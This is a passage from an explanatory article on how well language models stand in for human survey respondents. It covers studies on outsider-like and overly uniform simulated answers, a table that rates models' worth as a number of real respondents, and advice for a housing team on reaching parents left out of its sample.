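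Simulated participants may also be inaccurate. Wang and colleagues put the same questions to 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities, and to four models from 2023. They compared each model's answers with those of people who belonged to a group and those of outsiders imagining what it was like. When asked what life is like for someone with impaired vision, the models gave answers significantly closer to the outsiders' in 18 of 24 comparisons. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it talked about being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border.

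The models' answers were also too uniform. Their simulated non-binary people often complained that others ignored their pronouns, while real participants described more complicated situations, such as using two sets of pronouns. As one remedy, Wang and colleagues replaced a group's label with a name typical of the group, which often brought answers closer to those of Black participants but didn't fully match them. They also tried increasing the randomness of GPT-4's output, but it became nonsensical before it was as varied as people's answers.

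Models have improved greatly since 2023, but recent tests still find some of these problems:

- *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) had models answer questions on gender, politics and religion as particular people. The models tended to stick to certain viewpoints whoever they were playing, which the paper attributes to RLHF.
- Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, changed the entire identity in the prompt of a small open model, Mistral-7B. Its predictions moved by less than 2 percent of their error. Inside the model, the differences between political and economic groups resembled the real ones fairly well, but those between groups defined by race and religion did so only weakly.
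- *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026) found that models both invented differences between age and gender groups and flattened real ones.
- *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) cites a comparison in which 16 percent of people's answers were "not sure", against 4 percent of simulated answers. A team using simulated parents could therefore mistake indecision for a firm view.

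The best evidence on current models comes from *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which expresses a model's accuracy as a number of people. A model is worth 20 respondents if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of 20. The researchers tested models on 246 questions from a weekly US poll taken after the models' training, for 20 groups defined by demographics, party, ideology and vote. The best model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

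| How the researchers estimated a group's answers | Worth in real members of the group |
|---|---|
| Used the whole survey's result for every group | 15 |
| Asked the best model, with no survey results | 27 |
| Added the model's predicted gap between the group and everyone to the real overall result | 116 |
| Put the real overall result in the model's prompt | 163 |
| Did the same and added 25 real members of the group | 186 |

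On a yes-or-no question that splits a group evenly, a sample of 27 is typically off by about 10 percentage points, and a sample of 163 by about 4. The improvement comes from combining the model with answers from real people. This strong result shows that older findings can underestimate what models can now do with groups. But it is about the share of a group that picks each answer, so it doesn't test whether a model gives the group's own reasons or an outsider's version of them.

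The 20 groups were also large ones that pollsters often study. On surveys that included Africa and Latin America, even the best model was only as informative as 13 to 17 respondents. Bang and colleagues advise keeping full human samples for populations that are underrepresented online, which probably include many families in emergency housing. Asking several models adds little. On older surveys, 16 models together were as informative as 25 respondents, compared with 23 for the best model alone. When the best model was wrong by more than five points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93 percent of the time.

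These poll questions all came with a list of possible answers, so the models were doing something closer to estimating values than identifying them. A model equivalent to 163 respondents does not count as 163 people in the formula for missed values, because each new parent has a separate chance of raising something nobody has thought of, while 163 runs of one model draw on the same training.

A model can still help a team decide whom to look for. If the housing team asks a model what could go wrong with texting every phone number on file, the answer may well include violent partners, even if none of the 12 parents in the sample mentioned them. The team could then contact a refuge and ask the parents there whether the danger is real, what would make the messages safe, and what else the tool's design leaves out.
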